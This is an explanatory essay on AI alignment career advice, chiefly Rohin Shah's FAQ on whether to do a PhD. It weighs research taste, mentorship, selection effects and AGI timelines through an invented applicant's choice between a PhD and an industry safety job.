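# Rohin Shah's advice on whether alignment researchers should do a PhD

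## The FAQ and the research jobs it describes

AI alignment is research on making AI systems try to do what their designers intend. Rohin Shah, who leads such research at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote some widely copied career advice for people who want to join the field. He published it in the first days of January 2021 as *FAQ: Advice for AI Alignment Researchers*, a web page that answers the questions people most often email him. One of them is whether to first do a PhD, which in computer science commonly takes five or six years.

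Shah did a PhD himself. His page at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an academic group at UC Berkeley that works on alignment, lists him as a PhD student from 2014 to 2020. He was head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind by December 2025, when he recorded an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, called him one of the more influential people to come out of the field, and Shah replied that his opinions were his alone. He was still at the company in autumn 2026, when the DeepMind Institute, its outlet for essays on AGI, published an essay by him and Anca Dragan on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable.

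### Why Shah wrote it

Shah was running out of time to answer people individually. In announcing the FAQ, he quoted Andrew Critch, a CHAI researcher who had faced the same problem years earlier. In *From math grad school to AI alignment*, Critch described receiving many messages from mathematicians, mostly PhD students at top schools, who were thinking of moving into alignment. So many people were considering the field, and so few were working in it, that he and most of his colleagues could not mentor even all the well-qualified people who wrote. Critch called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because only new researchers could relieve the shortage of mentors. In response, he wrote instructions advising newcomers to read the basic arguments about AI risk, then three to ten papers from CHAI's bibliography. After that, they should either publish something at a leading machine learning conference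 or work out technical ideas of their own, and ask for a visit once their writing had impressed someone.

Shah guessed that Critch had written this in 2016 or before. He wrote that the field had since grown enormously, but so had the number of people considering it. He had been giving at least ten minutes to anyone who emailed him with questions, and doubted he could keep that up much longer. So he wrote down his usual answers, with help from Neel Nanda, Nandi Schoots and others who had summarised conversations with him. He hoped to keep the page current but didn't promise to.

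Shah also warned readers to be more skeptical of the FAQ than of his usual posts. He said he normally writes a blog post when he has something important and novel to say and is fairly confident of it. Many of the FAQ's answers were close to what other people in the field would say, and he was not very confident in many of them.

That warning deserves more weight than readers usually give to an author's modesty, because other guides have adopted Shah's advice. Adam Gleave's *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* uses one of Shah's central terms and credits him. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a career review that Shah checked before publication, sorts jobs in the same way. Someone who finds the same advice in all three places may therefore be reading Shah's tentative opinion each time.

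Charlie Rogers-Smith's 2022 guide, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, borrows the most from the FAQ. Rogers-Smith notes that he copied almost all of its part on types of work from Shah, with some small changes marked in square brackets, and Shah also gave him feedback. The "I" in that part is generally Shah. The copied text includes a count of researchers that Shah dated April 2022, so he was still revising the FAQ fifteen months after it first appeared.

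### Six kinds of work

Shah lists six kinds of job in direct technical research aimed at solving the alignment problem. He leaves out AI governance, building up the field and other supporting work. The descriptions below are his, as Rogers-Smith reproduced them, and the facts about employers and hiring date from 2022.

| Kind of work | Task | Skills | PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead (theoretical) | Propose and lead projects that take mostly thinking and writing, perhaps with a little programming | Extremely strong epistemics and research taste; strong knowledge of alignment | Helpful, not required |
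| Research contributor (theoretical) | A rare job; Shah knew of openings only at ARC, the Alignment Research Center | None listed; he refers readers to ARC's hiring post | Not stated |
| Research lead (empirical) | Propose and lead projects that achieve or understand something new with current machine learning systems | Strong research taste; strong knowledge of alignment and machine learning; moderate programming and machine learning engineering | Not strictly required, though most leads have one |
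| Research contributor (empirical) | Work in a team to carry out projects that others proposed | Strong programming; moderate research taste and knowledge of alignment; in most jobs, strong machine learning engineering | Not required |
| Professor | Lead a research agenda, mentor graduate students in it, teach classes | Strong research taste; strong knowledge of AI; moderate technical communication | Required |
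| Software engineer | Build the tools and tidy the code that let researchers run experiments faster | Strong software engineering, already in hand or quick to gain | Not mentioned |

In this field, "epistemics" means how well a person reasons under uncertainty. Rogers-Smith defines "research taste" as the ability to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing.

Shah asks more of theorists on both counts because they get so little feedback from reality. An engineer with a bad idea will often find out when the experiment fails, but a theorist can spend a long time on a mistaken argument without any sign that it is wrong. Theoretical work can be mathematical, which tends to end in a proof or a new formal framework, or conceptual, which is closer to philosophy and uses mathematics as one very good tool for telling whether a problem has been solved.

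Most of the named employers did empirical work. Shah lists DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research as hiring both leads and contributors, and universities as also hiring leads. Candidates for contributor jobs had to show that they could build things. Rogers-Smith quotes a rough test that DeepMind gave for its engineering post, which did not require a doctorate. A person who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, and whose interests fitted, would probably be worth interviewing.

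A professor does the work of a research lead, plus teaching and supervision. This is the only job for which Shah calls a PhD the clear first step, but that is weak evidence of what a PhD teaches, since universities ask for the degree regardless. He adds that the academic path typically does not test programming or machine learning ability, though students usually need both to get through the PhD.

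Shah is less enthusiastic about software engineering as a goal. The work matters because a large neural network may not fit on a single GPU, the kind of chip that trains it, so engineers have to write the framework that spreads it over many. They also reorganise messy codebases so that experiments take less time. But he advises aiming for this work only if people already have the skills or can gain them quickly, or if they think they could become world-class at engineering but not at any of the other jobs. People who already had the skills were in a good position. Rogers-Smith quotes Anthropic as saying that long experience of writing code was the hard part, and that machine learning was the easy part, which the company could teach.

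### Leads and contributors

The distinction that matters for the PhD question is between research leads and contributors, whom Shah earlier called "research helpers". A research lead adds value mainly by choosing good projects and leading them, while a contributor does so mainly by carrying projects out quickly. In Gleave's slightly fuller definition, a research lead generates and filters ideas and also decides how to respond to results, and so keeps making choices after the project has started.

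Shah does not think the two activities can be fully separated. A lead who cannot execute will make little progress. A contributor makes small decisions all day about how to move a project forward, which is why the table lists "moderate research taste" among the contributor's skills.

Employers differed in whether their job titles separated leads from contributors. In 2022 DeepMind had two titles, Research Scientist and Research Engineer, which roughly matched lead and contributor, while OpenAI and Anthropic called everybody a Member of Technical Staff. Engineers at DeepMind could still lead a project if they persuaded a manager and some collaborators that it was worth doing, but the company expected this only of scientists. Rogers-Smith, writing for himself, thought the boundary was becoming less distinct at Anthropic and OpenAI. He believed that both companies cared less about the PhD as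 a signal and that their research depended more on large-scale engineering than on finding new directions. If he was right, the contributor's skills were becoming more important at two of the largest employers while the guides were recommending graduate school to would-be leads. According to Wiblin's summary of the later interview, demand has since shifted further toward software engineering relative to machine learning research.

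### From job titles to PhDs

Shah divides the jobs this way mainly because, as far as he can tell, people with PhDs tend to fill the lead roles. He bases his advice on that observation and on an explanation of it.

DeepMind required a PhD for Research Scientists but not for Research Engineers, so its scientists would have had PhDs even if a PhD taught them nothing. Organisations without this requirement are more informative. Shah reports that even there, most of the people who end up choosing and leading projects seem to have PhDs. He explains this by saying that PhDs teach research skills "that are hard to learn by other routes".

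The observation is plausible, and others in the field share it. *What's the causal effect of a PhD*, a June 2022 reply to Rogers-Smith, accepts that leading alignment research and having a PhD are very strongly correlated. It attributes part of the correlation to "naked credentialism", naming DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory at the time, and then asks whether the degree itself makes people good at choosing problems. Shah's explanation is one possible answer, which he presents only as his opinion.

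A high share of PhDs among research leads could also come from a selection effect, a difference between groups that reflects who got in rather than what they were taught. Suppose, purely for illustration, that nine in ten research leads hold a PhD. Doctoral training might have turned capable people into leads, but the figure could be the same if nine in ten people with the potential to become leads had enrolled in a PhD because, at twenty-two, it was the obvious place to do research. Admission to the better programmes leaves plenty of room for such an effect. Rogers-Smith very roughly estimates that an applicant with a decent chance at a top-twenty machine learning programme already had a first-author workshop paper and a conference paper as about the third author. Such applicants have begun to show they can do research before the PhD has taught them anything.

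Employers without a formal rule might still have favoured people with doctorates when deciding whom to trust with a project. Shah's observation doesn't rule this out. If they did, a PhD would help someone get the job, whether or not it improved their research.

Which explanation is right matters a lot to someone deciding whether to do a PhD. If Shah is right about the teaching, a person who skips the PhD has to find the same training elsewhere, and may not manage to. If PhD graduates become research leads mostly because programmes select strong people, someone who could get into a good programme might become a research lead sooner without the degree. 80,000 Hours takes the optimistic view of the degree in its career review, telling people who could get into a top-ten machine learning PhD that this would put them on track to become a research lead. Shah and Gleave both reviewed the article,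 so it is not independent support for Shah's explanation.

### Ten leads without PhDs

Shah did not want readers to rely too heavily on the pattern. He wrote that, as of April 2022, he could name ten people without PhDs whose work was best described as that of a research lead and who seemed clearly worth funding. These examples show that the degree is not a precondition, but not how good the odds are without one, because Shah doesn't give the total number of leads he knew of or the number of people who tried to become one without a PhD and failed. Ten would contradict his generalisation if he knew of fifteen leads in all, but support it if he knew of two hundred.

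Shah added that someone can be worth funding now and still be making a mistake by not going to graduate school. For several of the ten, he found it plausible that they would be doing much better work in five years if they got a PhD than if they carried on as they were. Nobody else can check this guess, because it is about people he knew but does not name. It also considers only how good their work would be after five years, not how much useful research they would have given up in the meantime.

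## What a PhD is supposed to teach

Shah thinks PhDs teach research skills that are hard to learn elsewhere, and the skill that people in the field discuss most is research taste. When Rogers-Smith defined the term in a draft of *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, he sent readers to the FAQ's answer to "What skills will I learn from a PhD?" He thought people disagreed about PhDs mainly because they had different views on how well PhDs train taste and other skills useful for alignment, and secondarily because they had different views on how soon AGI will arrive.

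### Research taste

To decide whether a research question is worth pursuing, a researcher has to judge whether the project will work, for example whether the experiment can give a clear answer, and whether that answer would matter. Someone can be good at predicting which projects will work but bad at judging which ones matter. For instance, a small improvement to an image classifier may be very likely to lead to a publication but do nothing for alignment.

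The most detailed account of how people acquire taste comes from an essay in favour of PhDs by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, which mainly gives Adam Gleave's opinions. Gleave, like Shah, did his PhD at Berkeley. He thinks people can't aim for taste directly, because someone who only has ideas rarely succeeds in a very technical field. They have to work on a variety of projects and find out which ideas fail. Strong engineers and mathematicians can test more ideas in the same time, but they still have to learn from the results.

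### The feedback argument

A PhD could speed this up by giving students an experienced person's opinion before they run an experiment. Suppose a student proposes to train a classifier that detects, from a language model's internal activity, when the model is lying. The advisor predicts that the classifier will score well but that the score won't show it can detect lying. The false statements in the student's dataset are all about geography and the true ones are all about history, so the classifier could succeed by telling the two subjects apart. The student rebuilds the dataset with true and false statements about both subjects, then returns a week later to ask again, with a guess about what the advisor will say.

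That conversation might take an hour and save months. Gleave and colleagues advise students to learn the reasoning behind such predictions, and to practise predicting what as many good researchers as possible would say, including other professors, postdocs and senior students. Eventually students' own judgement will often differ from their advisor's, which Gleave takes as a sign that they are becoming research leads.

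His argument is about how often feedback arrives. Testing an idea can easily take six months, while a mentor can comment on a new one every week. The table, which is only an illustration, counts how many times each interval he mentions fits into five years of fifty working weeks each.

| Source of feedback | Interval | Number in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the student's own projects | Six months | 10 |
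| Comments on a shared document, which Gleave thinks are probably too rare to be enough | Three months | 20 |
| An hour with a mentor, the least that Gleave thinks most people need | Two weeks | 125 |
| A mentor's comments on ideas | One week | 250 |

The real gap is smaller than 10 against 250, because few students have 250 ideas and many of the weekly comments will be about the same project. Projects also produce smaller results along the way. Gleave accepts that in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, experiments produce results so quickly that working without a mentor may be only a slight disadvantage.

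A mentor's prediction is also weaker evidence than a result, because the mentor may be wrong. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) tested how well experts could predict which of two competing ideas from conference papers had done better on the papers' benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs of ideas about language models. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. Accuracy reached only 60% even when counting just the expert who scored best on each topic's questions.

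This test is small and harsh on mentors. With 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be from about 35% to 63%. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, and at least one of them had only two papers. More importantly, both ideas in each pair came from published papers, so the test probably left out most of the ideas that failed completely. Steering students away from those may be the most useful thing a mentor does. Still, Gleave expects an experienced mentor to sense immediately how promising an idea is, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that.

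The experts also often disagreed with each other. Wen and colleagues report that individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time. A student who learns to predict a single advisor may be learning that person's opinions more than how research turns out, which is a good reason to follow Gleave's advice and ask several people.

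More encouragingly, the same experiment suggests that predicting research results can be learned. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 pairs of ideas with known winners. Its accuracy on newer pairs rose from about 52% to 77%, and the full system scored 64.4% on the 45 pairs that the experts judged. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly assumes that such outcomes are very hard to predict but that earlier work contains patterns from which researchers form useful intuitions. A student, though, would have to study 24 pairs every working week for five years to see as many examples as the model did.

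### Gavin's 20% and Shah's 95%

In June 2022 Shah and Gavin, who wrote *What's the causal effect of a PhD* under the name "technicalities", discussed how likely a PhD is to improve someone's taste. Gavin was in graduate school mainly to acquire taste, which he hoped to get from hundreds of examples of good research decisions. He thought this depended entirely on the advisor's own taste and availability. He put the chance that a PhD improves taste at about 70% given a good, available advisor, and about 20% without that condition.

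These figures imply that Gavin thought good advisors were scarce. If 20% is the average for all students and 70% is the figure for those with a good, available advisor, then at most about 29% of students can have one, since 70% of 29% is about 20%.

Shah replied that the advisor might not be the only thing that matters. PhD students also talk to each other often and give each other feedback, and they try many ideas quickly and learn from the consequences. He listed reading lots of papers as a third possibility, but was "a bit skeptical" of it. His own estimate was about 95%, with or without Gavin's condition. He was counting any improvement at all, for someone starting a PhD at UC Berkeley right after a bachelor's or master's degree. He added that Berkeley might explain much of his confidence, because he didn't know other universities well.

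Gavin agreed about Berkeley. He had been thinking of something like the world's top 200 universities, without saying so.

So the two estimates measure different things. Shah estimated the chance that one of the strongest programmes in the world would make a new graduate at least slightly better at choosing research problems. Gavin gave an average over a much wider range of universities, and he hadn't said how much improvement would count. They did disagree about the advisor. Shah gave the same figure with and without a good one, so he must have thought that other parts of the PhD would usually produce some improvement by themselves.

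Some evidence for this comes from biology. Makowski's *Postdocs More Important to Grad Students' Skills than PIs Are* describes a study that followed 336 graduate students at 53 US universities for four years. (A PI, or principal investigator, is the professor who runs a lab.) Students' skills grew more in labs where postdocs and senior students took an active part in discussions, but the researchers found no such link for professors. This is a correlation, and labs with lively discussions may also be better in other ways. The result does fit what Gleave wrote as a PhD student in *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* (2020), that much of a PhD's value comes from conversations with other students.

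Nobody can decide whether to do a PhD from Shah's 95% alone, because almost everyone who spends five years on research, in a university or outside one, will get at least slightly better at it. The decision depends on whether a PhD would improve their taste more than whatever they would do instead. Gavin ended the exchange by suggesting a comparison of this kind, between a PhD and four or more years of independent work around a full-time job. Neither he nor Shah gave a probability that the PhD would improve taste more.

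A PhD might pass even this test just by giving people more time for research. Forty hours a week for five years comes to about 10,000 hours, while ten hours a week for four years comes to about 2,000. Someone with an offer of a full-time research job should compare the PhD with that job, which is a harder test.

### Selection effects and a possible experiment

The careers of people with PhDs can't settle the question because of selection effects. Defending PhDs in the comments on his essay, Gleave said he had seen plenty of people with flawed advisors become fine researchers. He took this as a sign that students learn from many other sources, including classes, labmates, postdocs and peer review, but conceded that the admissions process might explain much of their success.

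To get around this, Gavin suggested an experiment in *What's the causal effect of a PhD*. It would find many people who were close to accepting a PhD offer but still undecided, and ask them to let chance decide. Everyone would already have an offer, so the two groups should be about equally promising at the start, and a later difference in their research would probably come from the PhD. Gavin thought a university ethics board would probably approve, on the grounds that education is good, but he wasn't sure it should. He called the idea "slow and daft" and invited readers to think of a better one.

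The experiment would take at least as long as a PhD. The organisers would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect (half a standard deviation), and more if some people ignored the result of the draw. They would also need a way to measure taste. The test that Wen and colleagues gave their experts might measure how well people judge whether an idea will work, but not how well they judge whether it matters. The result would apply only to people who were undecided about doing a PhD, and those who are certain they want one may get more out of it.

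A cheaper study could compare applicants who only just got into a programme with those who just missed. Universities already have the records, though many of the rejected applicants would go on to do a PhD somewhere else. Until someone does a study like this, estimates such as Shah's and Gavin's rest on personal experience. Gavin asked whether that was enough to bet thousands of years of people's careers on.

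### Hobbhahn's objection

The strongest objection in the thread came from Marius Hobbhahn, who was doing a PhD at the time and later founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. He replied to *What's the causal effect of a PhD* that starting one had made him think PhDs were much less useful than he had expected. He still thought students benefited from spending thousands of hours on one topic, which also makes new topics less daunting, and from learning to work alone. During his first year, he had become much more comfortable thinking about problems when he couldn't ask anyone for help. He summed up a PhD as throwing a smart person at a hard problem to see what happens. The person learns things that may be valuable, but may also burn out.

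His main complaint was that people can learn most of these skills in other settings "with less suffering". So he would recommend applying for research jobs in industry, and thought that even future researchers should by default not do a PhD unless they want to be professors.

Hobbhahn's list of what a PhD teaches does not include choosing research problems. His objection is strong for the skills he does list, since a demanding research job can also make someone an expert and teach them to work alone. It applies less clearly to taste in research problems, which may be harder to practise in a job where somebody else chooses the projects.

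Gleave and colleagues also question how much of the suffering comes from the PhD itself. Gleave thinks any open-ended research path has many of the same drawbacks, because feedback is scarce and people easily tie their self-worth to their output. His impression is that independent researchers and people at some alignment nonprofits may have mental health as poor as that of PhD students, while people in more structured roles often do better. If he is right, following Hobbhahn's advice would spare a future research contributor a lot of unhappiness, but a future research lead might only postpone it.

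### Good habits and weak engineering

PhDs also teach habits that don't require much taste. Gleave's examples are having a baseline, running multiple seeds and reporting confidence intervals. A baseline is a simpler method that the new one has to beat. A seed is a number that sets the random choices in a training run. Results vary with the seed, so a single good run may be luck. A confidence interval shows how uncertain a measured result is. Gleave says a PhD will drill these habits into students even without an outstanding advisor, and that they are often missing from AI safety research by people who have neither done a PhD nor worked closely with an experienced researcher. These habits justify some kind of training, but they are a weak reason to spend five years on it, because a careful colleague could teach them much faster.

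One reader of his essay replied that many PhDs teach actively bad research methods and a style of writing that aims to sound smart instead of explaining clearly. Another, who had a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, estimated that students usually spend less than 1% of their working time developing and evaluating research programmes. That figure weakens the feedback argument less than it seems to, because Gleave's case already depends on a few hours being worth far more than the rest. An hour a week with a mentor is only 2.5% of a forty-hour week.

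The clearest gap in a PhD is machine learning engineering, which includes turning a research idea into a working model. Gleave called academia "far from ideal" for learning it, because advisors care mainly about research direction and fellow students are "at best adequate engineers". Rogers-Smith gives much the same warning in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, and adds that advisors probably won't put much effort into helping. This fits the feedback argument that students learn fastest where the people around them are skilled and pay attention to their work. Weak engineering can also slow the development of research taste, because a slow engineer takes longer to find out which ideas fail.

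A less obvious gap in PhD training is judging whether research matters. Gleave and colleagues say that a PhD is excellent training in predicting how a project will turn out, but does very little to help students judge whether the outcome matters for safety, unless other people in the programme care about alignment. This is a serious limitation for future alignment research leads, who are supposed to choose projects that reduce the risk from AI. It also means that the most convincing arguments for PhDs apply only to predicting outcomes, which is half of what people mean by research taste.

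A student may even pick up the wrong taste from the people around them. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, writes that advisors and collaborators probably shape researchers' taste. He asks researchers to consider how their own taste, or their community's, has been wrong. He also suggests reading the history of science to see why some people worked on important questions that their contemporaries ignored. When researchers visit a lab, PhD students often use the short meeting to pitch their own project, and Olah suspects they would learn more by asking how the visitor thinks about research. Gleave advises writing up the best ideas in a page or two and showing them to safety researchers, who can say whether the work would help, and to other AI researchers, who can say whether it is feasible and technically interesting.

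## Deciding on a PhD, an advisor and a topic

Someone with a PhD offer has to compare that programme and advisor with whatever else they could do for five years. Rogers-Smith lists questions to help with this decision in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*. Shah did not write them, so they are not the FAQ's advice.

### Seven questions and an invented applicant

Suppose Ines, who is 23 and has just finished a master's degree, has two offers. The first is a five-year PhD in a top-20 machine learning programme, with a stipend of $45,000 a year. The advisor studies why image classifiers fail on slightly altered pictures, and a grant for that work would fund Ines's first two years. The advisor has ten students and meets each of them every week. The second is an engineering job on the safety team of an AI company, for $100,000 a year. A manager would review her code every day, and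 a senior researcher would discuss her own ideas with her once a month.

| Rogers-Smith's question | What he concludes from the answer | Ines's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do you mainly want to do research, rather than engineering? | If no, don't do a PhD | Yes |
| Could you publish a first-author workshop paper and be about third author on a conference paper, during your first degree or soon after? | If no, maybe don't aim for a PhD, but try research first | She already has |
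| Would you feel a lot better with a lot more money? | He notes only that engineers probably earn upwards of $100,000 | No |
| Could you find a job where you would grow more or get better mentorship? | If yes, probably don't do a PhD | Unclear |
| Could your PhD work help alignment, directly or indirectly? | If yes, a PhD looks much better; if no, worse | From the third year |
| Would you be tied to a topic you aren't confident in? | If yes, a PhD looks worse | For two years |
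| Would you thrive with lots of freedom, weak incentives and perhaps little support? | If no, probably don't do a PhD | Probably |

Rogers-Smith treats a PhD as the default for future research leads and is looking for reasons to depart from it, so the questions can only count against a PhD, except the one about alignment, which can make it look better. He worries that people who did well as undergraduates drift into PhDs without knowing what they involve, and then burn out.

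Ines can skip the publication question, since it is for people deciding whether to apply. Rogers-Smith thought applicants needed two papers for a top 20 programme and more for a top ten one. Gleave, who had been involved in admissions at Berkeley, wrote in 2020 that applicants without any publications were extremely unlikely to get into a top-five programme. Both thought it could be worth spending a year or more on research before applying again. Publishing two papers as an undergraduate also takes luck, as Rogers-Smith points out, so a rejection at 21 is weak evidence about someone's ability.

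Money would matter more to many people than it does to Ines. She would give up $55,000 a year, or $275,000 over the whole PhD, not counting raises.

Ines wants to lead research, so the mentorship question matters most for her. Rogers-Smith thinks future research leads need, above all, a great researcher to mentor them and a good environment to practise in. He thinks people find this most often in a PhD and sometimes in industry. Over five years, Ines would have about 60 conversations about her own ideas at the company and up to 250 at the university. Her engineering would improve much faster at the company, but the conversations should count for more given her goal.

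The grant is the main weakness of the PhD offer, because students often want to change topic and Ines couldn't do so until her third year. Before accepting, she should ask the advisor whether she could spend part of the first two years on alignment. If so, the PhD is slightly better than the job on these questions. If not, she would spend two of the five years on work she doubts, and that would make it hard to justify turning down the job.

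She may also be wrong about how well she copes without structure. Rogers-Smith lists depression, anxiety, ADHD and high neuroticism as things that go badly with a PhD, though they don't rule one out. Enjoying a master's thesis is some evidence of fit. But *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who quit a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany, warns that a PhD lasts much longer and often comes with a different supervisor and topic.

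### Choosing an advisor

The reader who had accused many PhDs of teaching bad research methods also commented on Gleave's later essay in favour of PhDs. The reader thought almost any other job would be better preparation for a research career if an applicant couldn't get an advisor who seemed to produce clear, honest, high-quality research and treat colleagues with integrity.

Gleave accepted the standard and thought enough advisors met it that applicants need not compromise. He knew of labs that put publishing above everything and ignored fraud, or at least played down results that failed to replicate, and he advised applicants to avoid them no matter what. But he rejected the claim about almost any other job, because students learn good experimental habits and get help from many other people even when their advisor is flawed.

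Both would tell Ines to turn down a dishonest advisor, but they disagree about what she would lose by accepting one. The usual argument for PhDs counts against Gleave's view here. If students develop taste by learning to predict their advisor's judgements, an advisor who cares only about what will get published can do a lot of damage. Still, "almost any other job" goes too far, since most jobs involve no research.

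Gleave advises reading the advisor's papers closely and asking their students hard questions. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* recommends also talking to past students, who may well be more candid because current students still need the advisor's recommendation. Ines should try to find someone who left without finishing. She should also ask how much freedom students have, including whether the advisor already has a plan for them and how many of their ideas the advisor turns down. Some professors hire students for one specific project because they have won a grant for it, which removes much of the freedom that makes a PhD attractive.

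Rogers-Smith advises undergraduates looking for a research project to find a professor who supervises well and has time for them, and says this tends not to be the most famous one. They should also check that the professor regularly publishes at top conferences and that the work is relevant to deep learning, the study of large neural networks.

Gleave, by contrast, tells PhD applicants to aim for top groups, even if this means taking a year or two out to gain research experience. His main reason is that people often change topic, and only the top universities cover the whole range of AI research. A smaller department may have an excellent professor in one area, but choosing it means committing to that area in advance. He adds that in popular areas it is hard to keep up just by reading what others publish, and that prestige still seems to matter for getting a job as a professor. The two pieces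 of advice are compatible, since an applicant can choose a strong department first and then look within it for a professor who has time.

### Choosing a topic

Gleave's 2020 guide also puts the quality of the programme above the chance to work on a topic the student considers important. Students are likely to be much more productive at the end of a PhD than at the start, so Gleave thinks it may be better to focus on learning first. He still strongly encourages them to spend at least part of their time on making AI beneficial. He says most advisors will allow this, especially in the later years, but that students should check before accepting an offer.

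The best topic also depends on when a student expects AI to transform society. If that happens soon, Gleave thinks the systems involved will probably resemble current ones, which makes expertise in the latest machine learning very useful. If it is further off, becoming a good researcher in general matters more.

PhD students have a narrower choice of topics because universities have much less computing power than AI companies and no access to unreleased models. In the comments on *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, its author calls this a medium-sized problem. Academics can often show that an idea works on a small model, with about seven billion parameters, but someone with more computing power then has to like the idea enough to try it on a large one. Interpretability, theory, building benchmarks and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) are less affected. The author regularly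 dropped ideas for experiments for lack of computing power. This hurts training as well as output, because students learn little from ideas they never test.

Shah moved into alignment about halfway through his own PhD. He started in 2014 in program synthesis, which means getting computers to write programs from a description of what the programs should do. According to CHAI, he joined the group in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe, aligned AI was important. He worked there on AI systems that learn to help a person without knowing at first what that person wants, and finished his PhD in 2020.

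Shah's case shows that a student can switch to alignment halfway through a PhD and later lead research in it. It doesn't show how often this works, because students who wanted to switch but found no group to take them don't appear on CHAI's website. It also doesn't show whether his first three years helped, since he may have learned skills in program synthesis that he used later, or he may have become a good alignment researcher despite the late start. Starting late would also be a bigger disadvantage now. Someone who enrolled in autumn 2027 and followed the same schedule would start alignment research in 2030 and graduate in 2033.

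### The case made by someone who quit

*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* argues that most academic papers on AI safety have no effect on the world. Researchers spend months on a paper that the people who could use it never see or ignore. The author thinks companies are better because staff can put their own solutions into practice and hear about urgent problems as they arise. Academics, by contrast, often invent a problem and persuade themselves that it matters. An exception is fundamental research, which nobody expects to use immediately but which provides material for later breakthroughs.

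The author also calls PhDs poor places to learn, since a student may get only one meeting a week with a supervisor who might not know the area. Gleave, who considers weekly feedback one of the main attractions of a PhD, is comparing it with working alone, while the author is comparing it with working every day in a team. The author's comparison is more relevant to Ines, who has an offer from such a team, provided that the team discusses what to research as well as how to build it.

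The author does agree with Shah and Gleave that a PhD is good training in research taste. The essay also contains a good argument for PhDs that their defenders seldom use. If Ines turns down the job, the company will probably hire someone else who cares about safety, whereas the PhD place may go to someone with no interest in it if she declines. So she may add one more person to the field by accepting the PhD.

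One reader, who was promoting a doctoral training centre at Lancaster University, replied that anyone who wants to do research should take a PhD if they can get one. The reader called it the easiest source of research funding for people without a doctorate, and added that students can join fellowships and other training programmes while enrolled.

Before starting the PhD, the author decided to reconsider it later and to leave if it was no longer the right choice. When the time came, the author was unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed in the work's impact, and having planned the review made leaving easier. This is one person's experience of the German system, and the author is less confident about other countries. But anyone can set a review date in advance with no downside.

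### How much timelines matter

Ines also has to consider whether her research will still matter when she graduates. Lawsen (2023) argued in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* that people give this too much weight, and that how well a person suits a particular PhD matters far more. He was an advisor at 80,000 Hours but was speaking for himself.

Lawsen illustrated this with a forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions. In March 2023 its median date for AGI was July 2027, but forecasters gave only a 7% chance that AGI would arrive in 2027. They gave a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, about six years away, and a 9% chance that the question's conditions had already been met. Leaving out that 9%, the chance that AGI would arrive after a six-year PhD was 41/91, or 45%. If work done after AGI were worthless, he reasoned, a six-year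 delay would leave a career with 45% of its value. The PhD would then be worthwhile if it made the person's later work a bit more than twice as valuable.

This calculation treats the chance of having any useful time left after a PhD as if it were the share of useful time left. If AGI were certain to arrive in exactly seven years, a student would be sure to finish a six-year PhD first, but only a seventh of the useful time would remain. The two figures are equal if the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, because a new graduate can then expect as much time before AGI as someone starting a PhD today.

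The table below uses that assumption for a five-year PhD. It shows how many times more valuable a graduate's research would have to be than the work they would otherwise have done for the PhD to be worthwhile, if work after AGI counts for nothing. The last column allows for research during the PhD. Lawsen compares a PhD to an entry-level research job and mentions a paper that Collin Burns wrote in the second year of his PhD. However, American students often spend much of the first year or two in classes.

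| Years until AGI is as likely as not to have arrived | Break-even if research during the PhD is worth nothing | Break-even if it is worth half as much as the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |

So Lawsen is right about long timelines. Someone who shortens their AGI timeline from 20 years to 10 needs only a slightly better PhD to justify the time, but someone who goes from five years to three needs a much better one. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made a similar point in reply to Lawsen. He said that moving from 25 years to 20 would have little effect, but that the probability of AGI within ten years could matter a lot.

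Todd also thought early work was worth more than later work. He estimated that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and would still be growing by 10% to 20% when the danger arrived, so each additional person would matter less over time. Even at those lower rates, a year's work would lose a third to three-fifths of its value over a five-year PhD. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people can't do in one year what ten people can do in ten.

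Lawsen answered that a PhD replaces a person's most junior years, which are the least valuable. He added that research leads may become more useful as a field fills up with beginners who need direction, and that people working shortly before AGI will have a better idea of what it will look like. These replies strengthen Ines's case for a PhD, since she wants to be a research lead, but they would do little to strengthen the case for a future research contributor. Tristan Cook, another commenter, suggested that if timelines are shorter, people should require a better personal fit before choosing a PhD, which is also the most sensible way to read the table.

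By December 2026 the July 2027 median is seven months away, so Ines needs a newer estimate. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within five years, and that her research as a student would be worth half as much as her work at the company, a PhD has to make her later work at least 1.5 times as valuable. That would be hard to achieve, because the company would also be training her during those years.

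She could start the PhD and leave if AGI seemed to be getting closer. Lawsen notes that dropping out of a PhD is easier than getting into one. But she may not find out that timelines are short until AGI arrives, when it will be too late to leave. If she takes the job first and AGI turns out to be far away, she will still have time to go back and study. She therefore has a good reason to ask the university to hold her place for a year while she tries the job.

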